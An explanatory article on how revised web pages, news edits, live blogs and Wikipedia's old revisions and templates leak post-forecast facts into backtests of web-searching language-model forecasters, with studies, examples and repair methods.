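# Revised web pages and the leakage of later facts into backtests of forecasting

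## Backtests and the several dates of a web page

In a backtest of forecasting, a forecaster answers questions about past events using only what was public at a chosen earlier date, the forecast date. Researchers often run backtests on large language models that search the web before stating a probability. Searching is a problem because a web page can keep its address and date while its publisher rewrites the text. Such pages are called living documents, and they include Wikipedia articles, live blogs, tables of statistics and corrected news reports. A forecaster that opens one years later may find the answer to its question there. Date leakage is the general term for information from after the forecast date reaching the forecaster.

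The cleaner way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the wait can last months or years, which is too long for anyone who wants to compare new models as they come out. For example, on 18 November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether another state would join NATO before 2024. It took more than sixteen months to resolve, and a "no" would have taken over two years. A backtest avoids the wait by asking the same question after the outcome is known, so the answer can be scored at once.

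A backtest has to keep out facts from after the forecast date. The model may have learned the outcome in training, so researchers choose recent questions. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran their forecasting experiment only on questions from 2025, after the stated end of their model's knowledge. But choosing recent questions doesn't stop the search tool from fetching a page that someone rewrote after the forecast date.

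### What the forecast date demands

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, a benchmark for forecasting systems that search the web, put the condition in set notation. Write $t$ for the forecast date, $W_t$ for everything available on the web up to that moment, and $E_t$ for the evidence that the forecaster reads. A valid backtest needs

$$E_t \subseteq W_t,$$

so that every item of evidence was knowable at $t$. Knowable here means public by the forecast date, whether or not the forecaster would have found it. A figure in the annex of an obscure ministry report counts as knowable from the day the ministry posts the report, even if no search would ever have turned it up.

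A fact that became public after the forecast date fails the condition, even if the event happened earlier. If two governments sign a secret agreement in March and disclose it in June, a forecaster with a forecast date in April must not use it. El Lahib and colleagues instructed the model that checked their pages for leaks to count the later disclosure of an earlier secret as later information.

### Scoring the forecasts

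The usual measure of accuracy in this work is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the forecast probability of "yes", and let $y$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no. The score is $(p-y)^2$, averaged over all questions in a set, and lower scores are better. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

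A forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, with a mean of about 0.163. Suppose the search for the third question returns a page that an editor updated after the outcome was known, and the forecaster drops from 60% to 5%. The error on that question falls to 0.0025 and the mean to about 0.044. One leaked page has removed nearly three quarters of the measured error without making the forecaster any better at forecasting.

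Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. As Paleka and colleagues note, someone who always gives the correct base rate $b$ can expect a score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for coin-toss questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Measuring the effect of leakage therefore requires scoring forecasts made with and without the leaked pages on the same questions.

### Five dates for one page

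"The date of the page" can mean at least five things. Suppose that on Monday a sports site posts a preview of Saturday's match. A search engine's crawler finds the page on Tuesday, and a web archive saves a copy on Thursday. On Saturday night an editor replaces the preview, at the same address, with a report of the result.

| Date | In the example | What it tells about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | Saturday | Nothing about when anyone wrote it |
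| Publication date | Monday | The page existed by then; its present text may be newer |
| Indexing date | Tuesday | A crawler had found the page by then; its present text may be newer |
| Capture date | Thursday | Everything in the saved copy was public by then |
| Modification date | Saturday night | If the date is true, the present text is no newer than this |

If the forecast date is Friday, the publication and indexing dates both fall before it, so a filter that uses either one will admit the page with the final score on it. Only the capture date and the modification date limit how recent the text can be. A filter on accurate modification dates would never admit text rewritten after Friday, but it would discard every page edited since then, including this one, whose preview was good evidence on Friday. The capture date also has the advantage of not depending on the publisher's honesty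 or care.

### Where a search engine gets its dates

Publishers can declare a page's dates in several places. The most familiar is a visible line such as "Last updated". They can also add structured data, which is markup for machines to read, with fields for the publication date (`datePublished`) and the modification date (`dateModified`). A site can also list its pages in a sitemap, a file for crawlers, with a last-modified date (`lastmod`) for each page.

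The search engine does not have to use any of these dates. Google shows a "byline date" beside some results, which its documentation defines as Google's estimate of when the page "was updated or published". The date shown may therefore be that of first publication or of a later update. Google says it uses several factors to estimate the date because any one of them can be wrong. If it has been picking the wrong date, it asks publishers to remove as many other dates from the page as they can. It also asks them not to give the date of the event the page describes as the page's own date. Google requires a date but only recommends a time of day, which leaves some doubt about whether a page that changed on the forecast date did so before or after the forecast.

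Publishers have reasons to move dates forward. Google (2019) told them to change the visible date after a significant update, but warned them against refreshing a story without adding anything of substance. It also warned against lightly updating a story, deleting the original and redirecting readers to the new version. When a publisher does this, the old address leads to the new text, and the old text is gone from the site.

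Bing's *The Importance of Setting the "lastmod" Tag in Your Sitemap* reports a study of how well sites with at least one page in the Bing index declare their changes. About 58% of the sites had a sitemap that Bing knew of, and 84% of those sitemaps contained `lastmod` values. Of the sitemaps with values, 79% were correct, 18% were wrong, and 3% covered only some of the pages. Fewer than two in five sites therefore had a full set of correct modification dates. The most common fault was to give every page the time the sitemap was generated, which can make a page's date too late. In a backtest, a date that is too late does less harm than one that is too early, because it only causes a filter to drop a usable page instead of letting later facts in. Search engines also discount bad values. According to Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023), Google will eventually stop believing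 a site's `lastmod` dates if they do not match reality.

Some date filters do not use the publisher's dates. Microsoft's *Filter the answers that Bing returns* explains that the freshness filter in Bing's search service for programmers uses the day on which Bing first discovered a page, and that results may fall outside the chosen period when too few pages match. The service returned this discovery date in a field named `datePublished`, which is easily mistaken for the publication date. Microsoft still lists a freshness setting in its newer search tool for AI agents. An early Google operator, `daterange:`, likewise used the date on which Google found the content, according to an O'Reilly guide.

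Many backtests rely on Google's current date operators, `before:` and `after:`. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025) quotes Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, as saying that both were still in beta six years after their introduction. He said this was because site owners follow no common standard for marking dates, some pages have no date, and some owners do not indicate that they have updated an older page. Google offers the operators as a convenience for people searching the web, who can tolerate a few results from outside the date range, but in a backtest even one such result may contain the answer.

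### The date filter as a formula

Tao and colleagues write down what a researcher gets from such a filter. The search takes place at some later time $T$, after the question has resolved:

$$E_t^{\text{date}} = \{\, d \in S(Q, W_T) : \text{date}(d) \le t \,\}.$$

Here $Q$ is the list of queries and $S(Q, W_T)$ is the set of results that they bring back from the web as it stands at $T$. The condition after the colon keeps each result $d$ whose date is no later than $t$. (The ranking of those results is also that of time $T$, which is a separate problem.)

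Let $x_d(s)$ be the text of page $d$ at time $s$. The filter checks the page's publication date, $\text{date}(d)$, but then supplies the current text, $x_d(T)$, when the forecaster should read $x_d(t)$. The two texts are the same only if nobody changed the page between $t$ and $T$, and the publication date gives no information about that.

Tao and colleagues identify two opposite errors. The filter drops an undated page even if it was public at $t$, and it keeps a page with an early date even if the publisher has since replaced the content. Their example of the second error is a game preview that later becomes a box score, a table of the game's results and statistics.

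Their data give some idea of the scale of the first error. They collected search results for 150 prediction-market questions in September 2026, and only 36.8% of the documents came with a publication date. A strict filter would discard the rest. Part of this shortfall is due to the search services rather than the pages, because Tavily, one of the four services studied, reports no publication dates. Exa, another of the four, let undated pages through its filter, which avoided the first error but increased the risk of the second.

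Of the documents with a date, 6.7% had an impossible one, later than the moment the researchers retrieved them. This was typically because a preview carried the date of the coming event, a practice that Google's guidance forbids. If the forecast date is some days before the event, the filter removes the preview, which is only a nuisance. If the forecast date is the morning of the event and the filter compares only whole days, the page passes, and by time $T$ it may contain the result.

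Tao and colleagues avoid the formula by running their searches at $t$ and saving the results. The retrieval time then serves as the date, whatever date the pages display.

### The NATO question

The NATO question shows the second error in a real search. It would resolve "yes" if any state formally joined the alliance between 1 January 2021 and 1 January 2024. When the question opened, NATO had 30 members, the newest of which, North Macedonia, had joined in March 2020. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led Finland to apply, came three months after the question opened. Finland joined on 4 April 2023, and Metaculus resolved the question the same day.

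El Lahib and colleagues later searched for material on this question, with the cutoff set to the date it opened. The results included a tracker of candidates in the 2020 US presidential election on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The page displayed a last-updated date in 2020, but its text mentioned Finland's accession in 2023 and facts from 2024.

In the formula, $t$ is 18 November 2021 and $\text{date}(d)$ is some day in 2020. The condition holds, so the forecaster receives the page. Since the accession of any one state was enough for a "yes", a single sentence about Finland's accession gives the answer. A forecaster who had put the chance at 10% in November 2021 would score 0.81, a very bad result for what may have been a reasonable opinion at the time. One that read the tracker and answered 99% would score 0.0001.

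Careful researchers sometimes also extract the dates printed on each page and filter again. The tracker passes this second check too, because the modification date is itself false. A text cannot be older than the latest event it reports as past, so this one must date from 2024 or later, despite its date line. El Lahib and colleagues classify the case as unreliable metadata and do not explain how news of NATO got into an election tracker. An editor may have changed the page without updating the date line, or the site may now serve other content at the old address.

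### Revised text and its look-alikes

The text of the match preview itself changed. Other leaks look much the same in a list of search results but have a different cause.

Later facts can leak in through the material around an article. For a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021, El Lahib and colleagues' search returned an article from 2016. Its main text contained nothing later than the cutoff, but a box of related stories on the same page included a snippet about a launch in December 2023, which answered the question. The article's date was correct, and its author may never have changed the text. Paleka and colleagues note that comments and advertisements, as well as sidebars, can add present-day information to old pages.

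A search engine can also give a page the wrong date. El Lahib and colleagues searched for pages from before 7 October 2021 on the chance of a war between the United States and Iran, and received a CNN timeline covering the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The page's URL contains the date June 2025. Very probably, CNN had not yet made the page on the forecast date, and the search engine dated it years too early.

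The difference doesn't affect a forecaster's score, since the answer leaks either way, but it matters a great deal for repairing the backtest. If a publisher revised the text, an earlier version existed on the forecast date and was legitimate evidence, so discarding the page loses that evidence along with the leak. In the 2016 article, one can remove the box and keep the rest, though a record of edits to the article would not reveal the problem. A page that did not exist on the forecast date has no earlier version to recover, so the only correct treatment is to leave it out. The cases can also overlap. If the Council on Foreign Relations did rewrite its election tracker, that page has both revised text and a wrong date.

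The search result alone often does not show which of these has happened. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the search to January through September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but prominently mentioned the prize, which the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced only in October. The site may have posted a page about the group in January and added the prize in October, or the mention may have come from a headline beside an older article. The whole page may also date from October, and the search engine may have taken the January date from somewhere else on it.

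A copy of the page saved between 14 January and the announcement would largely settle this. If the copy had the same article without mentioning the prize, the publisher revised the text. If the article was identical and only the rest of the page differed, the leak came from the rest of the page. If no such copy can be found, the question stays open, because archives miss many pages.

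## How news stories, live blogs and corrections change after publication

News organisations usually update an online story by replacing the text at its existing address, so the site shows only the latest version, whereas a printed newspaper carries new facts in the next edition and leaves the old one unchanged. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues, 2024) notes that publishers can change a story online at any time after release.

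A hypothetical example shows how a news story usually changes after publication. The question is whether US senators will agree on a budget by Friday, and the forecast date is Tuesday at 6 p.m.

| Time | What the newsroom does | Address | Displayed date | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Posts a two-sentence alert | New, with words from the first headline | Tuesday | Senators are negotiating |
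| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | Expands the alert into an article | Same | Tuesday | Quotes from both parties; one senator expects the talks to fail |
| Wednesday | Writes a new headline and lead paragraph | Same | Tuesday, "updated Wednesday" | Senators have reached a deal; the senator's prediction has gone |
| Thursday | Adds background | Same | Tuesday, "updated Wednesday" | A new paragraph on how markets took the deal |
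| Friday | Corrects the size of the budget and appends a notice | Same | Tuesday, "updated Friday" | The right figure, with a note about the wrong one |
| Next Monday | Fixes a misspelt name without notice | Same | Tuesday, "updated Friday" | Otherwise as on Friday |

A news site might publish a story about a possible deal at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, then revise it on Wednesday to report the deal in the first paragraph. A forecaster asked on Tuesday whether the deal will happen should read the Tuesday version, but a filter on publication dates still admits the revised page, which contains the answer. The page's "updated" line gives the time of one change but not what changed, so a researcher who opens the page a month later can't tell whether the deal was already in the text on Tuesday. Other sites may show only the original date or replace it with the latest one.

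Deleting mentions of the deal from the current text would not restore Tuesday's article, because the editor also removed the senator's prediction. That prediction was reasonable evidence on Tuesday, even though it turned out to be wrong.

A match preview that becomes a report of the result changes in the same way, except that hardly any of the original text survives. When Tao and colleagues reran their searches after the questions had settled, most of the leaking items were final scores, earnings releases and logs of product changes. Ordinary news articles can also leak. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running backtests on the live web, gives the example of an article published before the forecast date to which an editor later adds the outcome.

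### Headlines and addresses

A revised headline can reveal the outcome in search results, before the forecaster opens the page. Verma and Jaidka (2024) collected 78,910 pairs of headlines, before and after an edit, for *The MediaSpin Dataset*. In one pair, the original headline suggested that an irate gambler may have caused a terrorism scare at a casino in Manila. The replacement was "36 Bodies Are Found at Manila Casino". A forecaster with a question about the death toll would see the answer in the search results.

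Other pairs in the dataset differ only in wording. One headline about coronavirus testing lost the words "in U.S." and gained an attribution to a health official. Verma and Jaidka built the dataset to study media bias, and about three quarters of the pairs come from the Washington Post, so it can't show what share of revised headlines contain later facts. Newsrooms also change headlines for other reasons, including to draw more readers to a story, according to the newsletter Productivity, Without Privilege.

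Changed headlines are common across news outlets. For *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant*, Guo, Kondracki and colleagues (2022) collected more than 41,000 pairs of original and changed headlines. Princeton CITP's *All the News That's Fit to Change*, which draws on 2.5 million headlines, found that every site it covers had many articles with more than one headline.

A story's web address often shows that its headline has changed. According to Gruber (2018), most publishing systems build the readable end of the address from the original headline, and most sites keep it when the headline changes, since a new address would need a redirect from the old one. Many news sites also leave the old headline in the page's HTML title, which the browser shows in its tab. The budget story might still have "senators-negotiate-budget" in its address even after its headline announces the deal. A mismatch proves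 that someone replaced the headline, though it doesn't show when. Editors can also rewrite a whole article under its first headline, so a matching address is only weak evidence that the article is unchanged.

Some publishers change an article's web address after publication. Productivity, Without Privilege describes changing addresses and republishing articles as a common way to attract the attention of news aggregators. It also mentions nytdiff, an account that posts changes to the New York Times's headlines, addresses and summaries. A new address complicates a backtest because any archived copy of the earlier text is likely to be under the old address, which the researcher may not know.

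### How many articles change, and how soon

The largest body of evidence is *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.2 million articles in 4.6 million versions. It covers 22 outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada between 2006 and 2021, though only four of them (the BBC, the Guardian, the New York Times and the Washington Post) are covered after 2018. Each web address counts as one article, with a new version whenever the text published there changes. The versions come from NewsSniffer and DiffEngine, which monitor news pages for changes. The collection contains only published versions, not drafts, according to an earlier technical report on it (Spangher and May, 2021).

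Articles have 3.6 versions on average, including the first. The median number of updates is two, so at least half of the articles changed after publication. The average varies widely by outlet, with more than nine versions per article at the Toronto Star and about 1.5 at Fox News.

These counts also depend on the tracker. The BBC appears in the collection twice, with about 4.0 versions per article from NewsSniffer and 2.3 from DiffEngine. The two sets cover different years, so the BBC may have changed how often it revises articles, but one tool may also have checked the pages more often than the other. A tracker misses any version that an editor replaces between two checks, so the counts are minimums.

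The time between versions ranges from weeks to minutes. Spangher and colleagues sorted the outlets into four groups by how fast they update:

| Group | Median time between versions |
|---|---|
| Tabloids and magazines | 21 days |
| Outlets that update about daily | 0.9 days |
| Outlets that update two or three times a day | 8.4 hours |
| Breaking-news outlets | About 1 hour 20 minutes |

A forecast date without a time is too coarse for breaking news, because an article may go through several versions in a day. The risk of leakage is probably highest for articles published shortly before the forecast, since most of their edits were still to come. Researchers could exclude those articles, but forecasters depend on recent material. In Tao and colleagues' replays, which ran a new round of searches every two days, 92–95% of the items the models cited were first found in the latest round.

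### What editors do to the sentences

To measure how the text changes, Spangher and colleagues compared each version with the next, sentence by sentence. A sentence without a counterpart in the older version is an addition, and one without a counterpart in the newer version is a deletion. Two matching sentences with different wording are an edit. To decide whether a sentence $a$ matches a sentence $b$, they computed the score

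$$m(a \to b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u \in a}\,\max_{v \in b}\, r(u,v).$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in $a$, and $r(u,v)$ measures how similar the words $u$ and $v$ are. The formula finds the most similar word in $b$ for each word in $a$, then averages those similarities. It only matches words from $a$ to $b$, so a short sentence that an editor has merged into a longer one still scores high and counts as edited.

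Between one version and the next, editors changed 17.6% of sentences, added 6.8%, deleted 3.6% and moved 1.1%. In an article's early versions, they changed roughly 20%, added 10% and deleted few. In later versions, they added about 5% and deleted about 5%. The count of edits is less certain than these percentages suggest, because Spangher and May counted 8.9 million changed sentences in 2021 and the 2022 paper counted 26.6 million in a collection of almost the same size.

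By this definition, an edit can reverse what a sentence reported. The people who checked the matching were instructed to pair "The senators are still negotiating the details" with "The senators have reached a deal", a death count of 23 with a later count of 50, and a report that a man was presumed missing with one that he had been found at home. A backtest that removed every added sentence but kept the edited ones would still include all three outcomes.

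Edits and additions cluster near the top of an article, and deletions near the end. This fits reporters' practice of putting the most important information first. A later fact is therefore likely to appear in the opening lines, so giving the forecaster only the start of each page does not prevent leakage.

A sentence's position in an article can reveal later information even if its wording hasn't changed. Journalists interviewed by Spangher and colleagues said that uncertain information tends to appear low in an article and move up once the newsroom has confirmed it. If a sentence was tenth on the forecast date and is now first, its position reflects later reporting.

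Software that detects mentions of events gives a rough estimate of how many edits concern the facts. It found an event in 43.5% of edited sentence pairs, and in 37.1% of those the event differed between the two versions, which is about 16% of all edited pairs. The most frequent changes include "injured" to "died" and "election" to "won", either of which could settle a forecasting question. They also include "meeting" to "talks", which usually mean the same thing, so 16% is probably an overestimate of the share of factual edits.

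### Which edits would change a forecast

A later project sorted the changes by purpose. For Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *NewsEdits 2.0*, professional journalists labelled 9,200 pairs of sentences from 507 pairs of article versions. A factual edit might update an event or add a quotation, a stylistic one might simplify a phrase, and a narrative one might add background or analysis. A model trained on these labels then sorted changes across the larger collection:

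| Change to the sentence | Factual | Stylistic | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 358,900 | 104 | 840,329 |
| Deleted | 21,671 | 6,088 | 330,039 |
| Edited | 102,499 | 644,243 | 411,292 |

About 18% of all these changes are factual, and three quarters of those are added sentences. More than half of the edited sentences changed only in style, which does no harm in a backtest. The counts are approximate because the model's best F1 score for recognising factual changes was 59.4, where 100 would mean that it found every one with no false positives.

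The share of factual changes also varies by subject. It was 5.9% in politics, 5.1% in stories about elections and 1.6% in business. These percentages are far below the 18% from the table, so they are more useful for ranking subjects than for estimating rates. The ranking is a problem for backtests because many forecasting questions are about politics and elections.

Narrative changes can also leak later facts. The paragraph on the markets in the budget story is background, but it presupposes the deal. Background can even answer a question on another subject. For example, an article about a strike may gain a sentence saying that the central bank has since raised interest rates, which is a leak if it bears on the question being forecast. Only changes to spelling, grammar and house style are harmless for every forecasting question.

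The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. *NewsEdits 2.0* includes a sentence that first read that the White House "is on lockdown" after a vehicle struck a barrier. In the next version, it "was on lockdown for about an hour". The edit only changes the tense and adds a few words, but a forecaster who sees the later version learns how long the lockdown lasted.

The sentences that editors update are often the ones a forecaster would most want to read in their original form. Spangher and colleagues examined 100 sentences by hand. Of those with a factual update, half described a recent event, compared with 8% of the others, and 28% contained statistics, also compared with 8%. Their model marked "His trial has not yet started" as very likely to change. A sentence like this describes the situation on the forecast date, but the current version of the article may give the verdict instead.

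These cues are too weak to pick out the stable sentences. A former journalist tried to predict from single sentences which would get a factual update and reached an F1 score of 41.2. The best model reached 25.4.

### Corrections and edits without notice

A correction can look the same as an update when two versions of a story are compared, because in both an editor replaces one statement with another. They differ in whether the old statement was true when the newsroom published it. A death count of 23 may have been right on the day, in which case the 50 that replaced it is a later fact. An example of a correction is a story in NewsEdits with a notice, dated 7 March 2012, that an earlier version had mistakenly given a car's speed at the time of a crash as 140 mph.

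A researcher has to restore the original error to recover what a forecaster would have read before a correction. Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that a poll puts the challenger ahead by 52% to 42%, but it has swapped the two figures and corrects them on Wednesday. A forecaster who relies on the article on Tuesday might give the challenger a 70% chance of winning. In a backtest with the corrected article, the same forecaster might say 30%. If the challenger loses, the squared error drops from 0.49 to 0.09.

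The corrected article does not reveal the election result, and the right figures were probably available from the polling company on Tuesday, so a check for later events would not flag the page. But a forecaster that reads the corrected version avoids a mistake it could well have made at the time. That may be acceptable when the backtest is only meant to compare how several models reason from the same articles, since all of them get the corrected text, but it is a problem when the aim is to measure how accurate the forecaster would have been on Tuesday.

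Correction notices sometimes let a reader restore a story's original wording. According to a notice dated 19 November 2012, for example, a story had used "gargoyles" where it should have used "spires". Another notice corrects a story that had wrongly attributed certain comments to a NATO spokesman. That notice has no date, so it alone doesn't show whether the newsroom made the correction before or after a given forecast date.

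Newsrooms have written rules for correction notices. Under the Associated Press's statement of news values, for example, staff must label a correction as a correction, not as a fix or a clarification. These rules cover errors, not updates to a developing story. When new facts emerge, newsrooms often change the text without listing what they changed.

In a sample from NewsEdits, Spangher and colleagues found 14,301 corrections among the added sentences. They searched for a short list of terms, including "was corrected" and "earlier error", but also "version" and "article", which must also match some ordinary sentences. The full collection has 10.2 million added sentences, so correction notices seem rare compared with other edits, and a page without one may still have changed many times.

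*NewsEdits 2.0* labels corrections and updates to events separately, but its model is much less accurate at assigning these detailed labels than at telling factual edits from stylistic ones. The published counts therefore do not give a reliable ratio of corrections to later facts.

### Live blogs

A live blog collects short reports on a continuing event at one web address. Each entry has its own time stamp, and the newest is usually at the top. A summary of the main points often appears above the entries, and editors rewrite it as the event goes on. They may also change old entries in place.

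Using time stamps to delete everything added to a live blog after the forecast date leaves an incomplete copy of the page as it stood then. If the blog covers an election night and the forecast is made as of 10 p.m., the researcher has to remove the later entries and also the headline and summary, because they now announce the winner. The forecaster then gets the early entries without the summary that appeared above them at 10 p.m., which a reader arriving at that time would probably have looked at first.

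The remaining entries may have changed as well. At 9.40 p.m. the blog reports that a party leads in 12 of the first 30 districts to declare. At midnight an editor adds to the same entry that the party went on to win 19 of them. The entry is still stamped 9.40 p.m., so the cut keeps it, along with the later result. Cutting by time stamp therefore has the same flaw as filtering whole pages by publication date. It restores the early entries exactly if nobody has since edited or deleted any of them. Embedded material needs a separate check, because a vote counter inside an early entry may display the latest count.

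Markup can improve the cut when a site supplies it. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for structured data, has a type called `LiveBlogPosting`, with fields for the start and end of the coverage and a list of updates. Each update can have its own publication and modification dates. If the modification dates are present and accurate, the researcher can drop entries that were changed after 10 p.m. This removes the 9.40 p.m. entry. Its original report of 12 districts is lost too, because the markup gives the time of the last change but not the earlier wording.

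## Wikipedia articles and what their revision histories recover

Unlike the markup of a live blog, Wikipedia keeps the earlier wording of its articles. Every time someone saves an edit, MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, stores the new text as a separate revision with the time of the edit. To see what an article contained on the forecast date, a researcher can open the revision that was current then from the article's "View history" tab.

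A site's own revision history is also more complete than outside archives. Jones, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki*, give the example of an article about Jaime Lannister, a fantasy novel character, on a fan wiki that runs on MediaWiki. Editors saved 29 revisions between May and December 2009, but the Internet Archive had one copy from 15 April 2009 and the next from 27 March 2010. For a forecast date in October 2009, the wiki has the article's exact wording on that date, while the archive's latest earlier copy is from April.

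A revision's text was public as soon as its editor saved it, so its time stamp is as useful as a capture date. Readers may have seen a slightly older version, because some language editions, including the German one, show most visitors the latest version that an experienced editor has checked. Anyone could still find the unchecked text in the history, so it counts as knowable.

### Requesting the revision for a forecast date

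A Wikipedia article's history page lists every change from newest to oldest, and clicking a date opens that revision (*Help:Page history*). For hundreds of articles, it is easier to write a program that fetches the revisions through MediaWiki's API.

If a researcher knows only the day on which the NATO question opened, the safe choice is to take its first moment as the forecast date. The request for the English article on NATO then has these parameters:

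```
action=query
prop=revisions
titles=NATO
rvstart=2021-11-18T00:00:00Z
rvdir=older
rvlimit=1
rvslots=main
rvprop=ids|timestamp|content
```

MediaWiki starts at the time in `rvstart`, goes backwards (`rvdir=older`), and stops after one revision (`rvlimit=1`). The result is the last revision saved at or before midnight, with its number, time and text. A researcher who knows the hour the question opened can use that instead of midnight.

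Researchers can easily set the wrong direction when requesting an article's last revision before the forecast date. An example in MediaWiki's API help combines a start time of 1 May 2006 with `rvdir=newer` to list the first five revisions made after that date. With a limit of one, the same setting would return the first revision after the forecast date. That revision is usually almost the same as the correct one, so a quick look at a few articles may not reveal the error, but the one edit between them may contain the answer to the forecasting question. Leaving out the start time is worse. The default direction, according to the API help, is "older", which lists the newest revision first, so the request would return today's article.

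The direction setting works for only one page per request, so a program has to request each article separately. If an article did not exist on the forecast date, the response contains no revision, and the researcher should leave the article out instead of using its oldest version. The program should compare the returned time stamp with the forecast date and save the revision number so that others can fetch the same text.

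### Why an old revision is not the old page

Editors write articles in wikitext, a simple markup language, which MediaWiki turns into the HTML that browsers display. Much of a page can come from templates and modules stored outside the article. A template is wikitext on its own page that many articles can include by name, and a module does a similar job with program code. They produce, among other things, the infobox at the top right of many articles and the boxes of related links at the bottom.

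*WikiHist.html* (Mitrevski, Piccardi and West, 2020) illustrates this with the first words of the article on Niue, an island country in the Pacific. The wikitext contains `{{lang-niu|Niue}}`, a call to a template for words in the Niuean language. The reader sees the word "Niuean", linked to the article on that language, followed by the name in italics. Neither the link nor the word "Niuean" is in the article's wikitext.

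When someone opens an old revision, MediaWiki combines the old wikitext with the latest versions of its templates and modules. Let $w(s)$ be an article's wikitext at time $s$, let $m(s)$ be the templates, modules, images and outside data as they stood at that time, and let $R$ be the process that builds the page. A reader on the forecast date $t$ saw

$$x(t) = R(w(t),\, m(t),\, t),$$

but someone who opens the same revision at a later time $T$ sees

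$$R(w(t),\, m(T),\, T).$$

The last input is the current time, which some templates use. If the November 2021 version of the NATO article includes a template that lists the member states, the old text now appears with a list that includes Finland. The article's history would not show why, because the editor who added Finland changed only the template.

| Part of the page | What an old revision shows today | Where to find the old state |
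|---|---|---|
| Article text | The text as its editor saved it | The article's history |
| Templates and modules | Their latest versions | The history of each template or module |
| Images | The latest file under the same name | The history of the file |
| Values from Wikidata | The current values | The history of the Wikidata entry |
| Ages and other results computed from the date | Results for today's date | A new calculation with the forecast date |
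| Links to other articles | Whether the other article exists today | The date on which someone created it |
| Styles and scripts | Their latest versions | Their own histories |

The user gangleri reported the problem to MediaWiki's developers as early as version 1.3, and pointed out that comparisons of two revisions also ignore changes in templates. Another user, netvirus, later asked for old revisions to load the templates and images of their own time, and described how an old revision can display the wrong template. Editors rename a template, update the articles that use it, and then create a different template under the old name. Old revisions still call the old name, so they now display the new template, which was never part of them.

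Images can also reveal an outcome. Jones and colleagues opened a revision from 5 July 2013 of a Wikipedia article on same-sex marriage in the United States. Its text described the law of that month, but its map was the current one from 2014. The map's file history includes an update of 21 March 2014, made after a court struck down Michigan's ban. A forecaster that can read images would see the answer to a July 2013 question about the ban. Wikipedia had kept the 2013 map but did not show it with the old text. The one exception, according to Mozilla's *Help:Page history*, is that an old revision keeps its old image if editors uploaded the new one under a different file name.

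Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that stores structured data, causes the same difficulty. An infobox may take a country's population or head of government from it. The old wikitext then contains only an instruction to fetch the value, and MediaWiki fetches today's value when it renders the page. The infobox could therefore reveal the answer to a question about whether a prime minister will leave office, even if nobody has edited the article since the question was posed. A researcher can recover the old value from Wikidata's own revision histories, but this takes a separate request for each entry.

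Templates that compute something from the date need a different repair. *Help:Page history*, a guide for users of another wiki, warns that time-based variables in an old revision use the current date. For example, if a template calculates the age of a politician born in March 1950, the revision from the day the NATO question opened now gives her age as 76, although she was 71 that day. This does not disclose an outcome, but it gives a wrong fact to a forecaster judging whether she will run again. More seriously, a template can replace "will take effect" with "took effect" after a certain day, even if the government has meanwhile postponed the law.

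The stored wikitext avoids all of these errors, but it leaves things out. Mitrevski and colleagues counted 475 million links between articles in the HTML of English Wikipedia on 1 January 2019, of which only 171 million (36%) were also in the wikitext. Most of the others came from infoboxes and boxes of related links. Readers use few of these missing links, which made up just 7.2% of the links with more than ten clicks that month. A forecaster that reads for facts probably loses less than the overall link count suggests, but it may lose a table or a reference that a template supplied.

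### Rebuilding pages with their old templates

Mitrevski and colleagues rebuilt the whole history of English Wikipedia up to 1 March 2019, using templates from the time of each revision. Their dataset, WikiHist.html, contains 580 million revisions of 5.8 million articles. They ran their own copies of MediaWiki and added a program that intercepts each request for a template or module and supplies the latest version older than the article revision. The work took 42 days on four large servers and cost 1,462 Swiss francs.

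Pages in WikiHist.html still differ slightly from what a forecaster would have seen. If an article was last edited in June and its template was updated in October, a forecaster reading it in November would have seen October's template, but WikiHist.html uses the template as it stood in June. This error leaks no later facts, because it only makes part of the page too old. A researcher who rebuilds pages for a backtest can avoid it by using the last version of each template before the forecast date instead of the last version before the article's revision.

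Deleted templates are a harder problem, since their histories are missing from the files that Wikipedia publishes. MediaWiki leaves raw wikitext in place of a missing template and an error message in place of a missing module. Editors later deleted a popular module named HtmlBuilder, and its absence caused a visible dip in the number of links for 2014 and 2015. When editors had deleted a template and later recreated it under the same name, Mitrevski and colleagues used the oldest surviving version, even for articles from before the deletion. That is a sensible approximation for studying links, but in a backtest it could put later text into an early page.

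The MediaWiki software has also changed, so the same wikitext could have produced different pages over the years. Mitrevski and colleagues compared revisions with Internet Archive copies from before and after version changes and found no noticeable differences, so they used a single version of MediaWiki throughout.

WikiHist.html ends too early to test current language models, which may have learned everything in it during training. Its method is still useful because the code is public and a backtest needs hundreds of articles, not millions.

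Jones and colleagues wrote an extension that MediaWiki sites can install to support Memento, a standard for requesting web pages as of a given date. A visitor's software sends a date, and the extension finds the matching revision and loads the templates that belong to it. In 2014, they had only a prototype for images. MediaWiki's documentation described a setting for the time of an image, but the program only checked whether the setting had a value and never used the time. They worked around this by taking the right file from the image's history, but someone had to clear MediaWiki's stored copies before the old image appeared.

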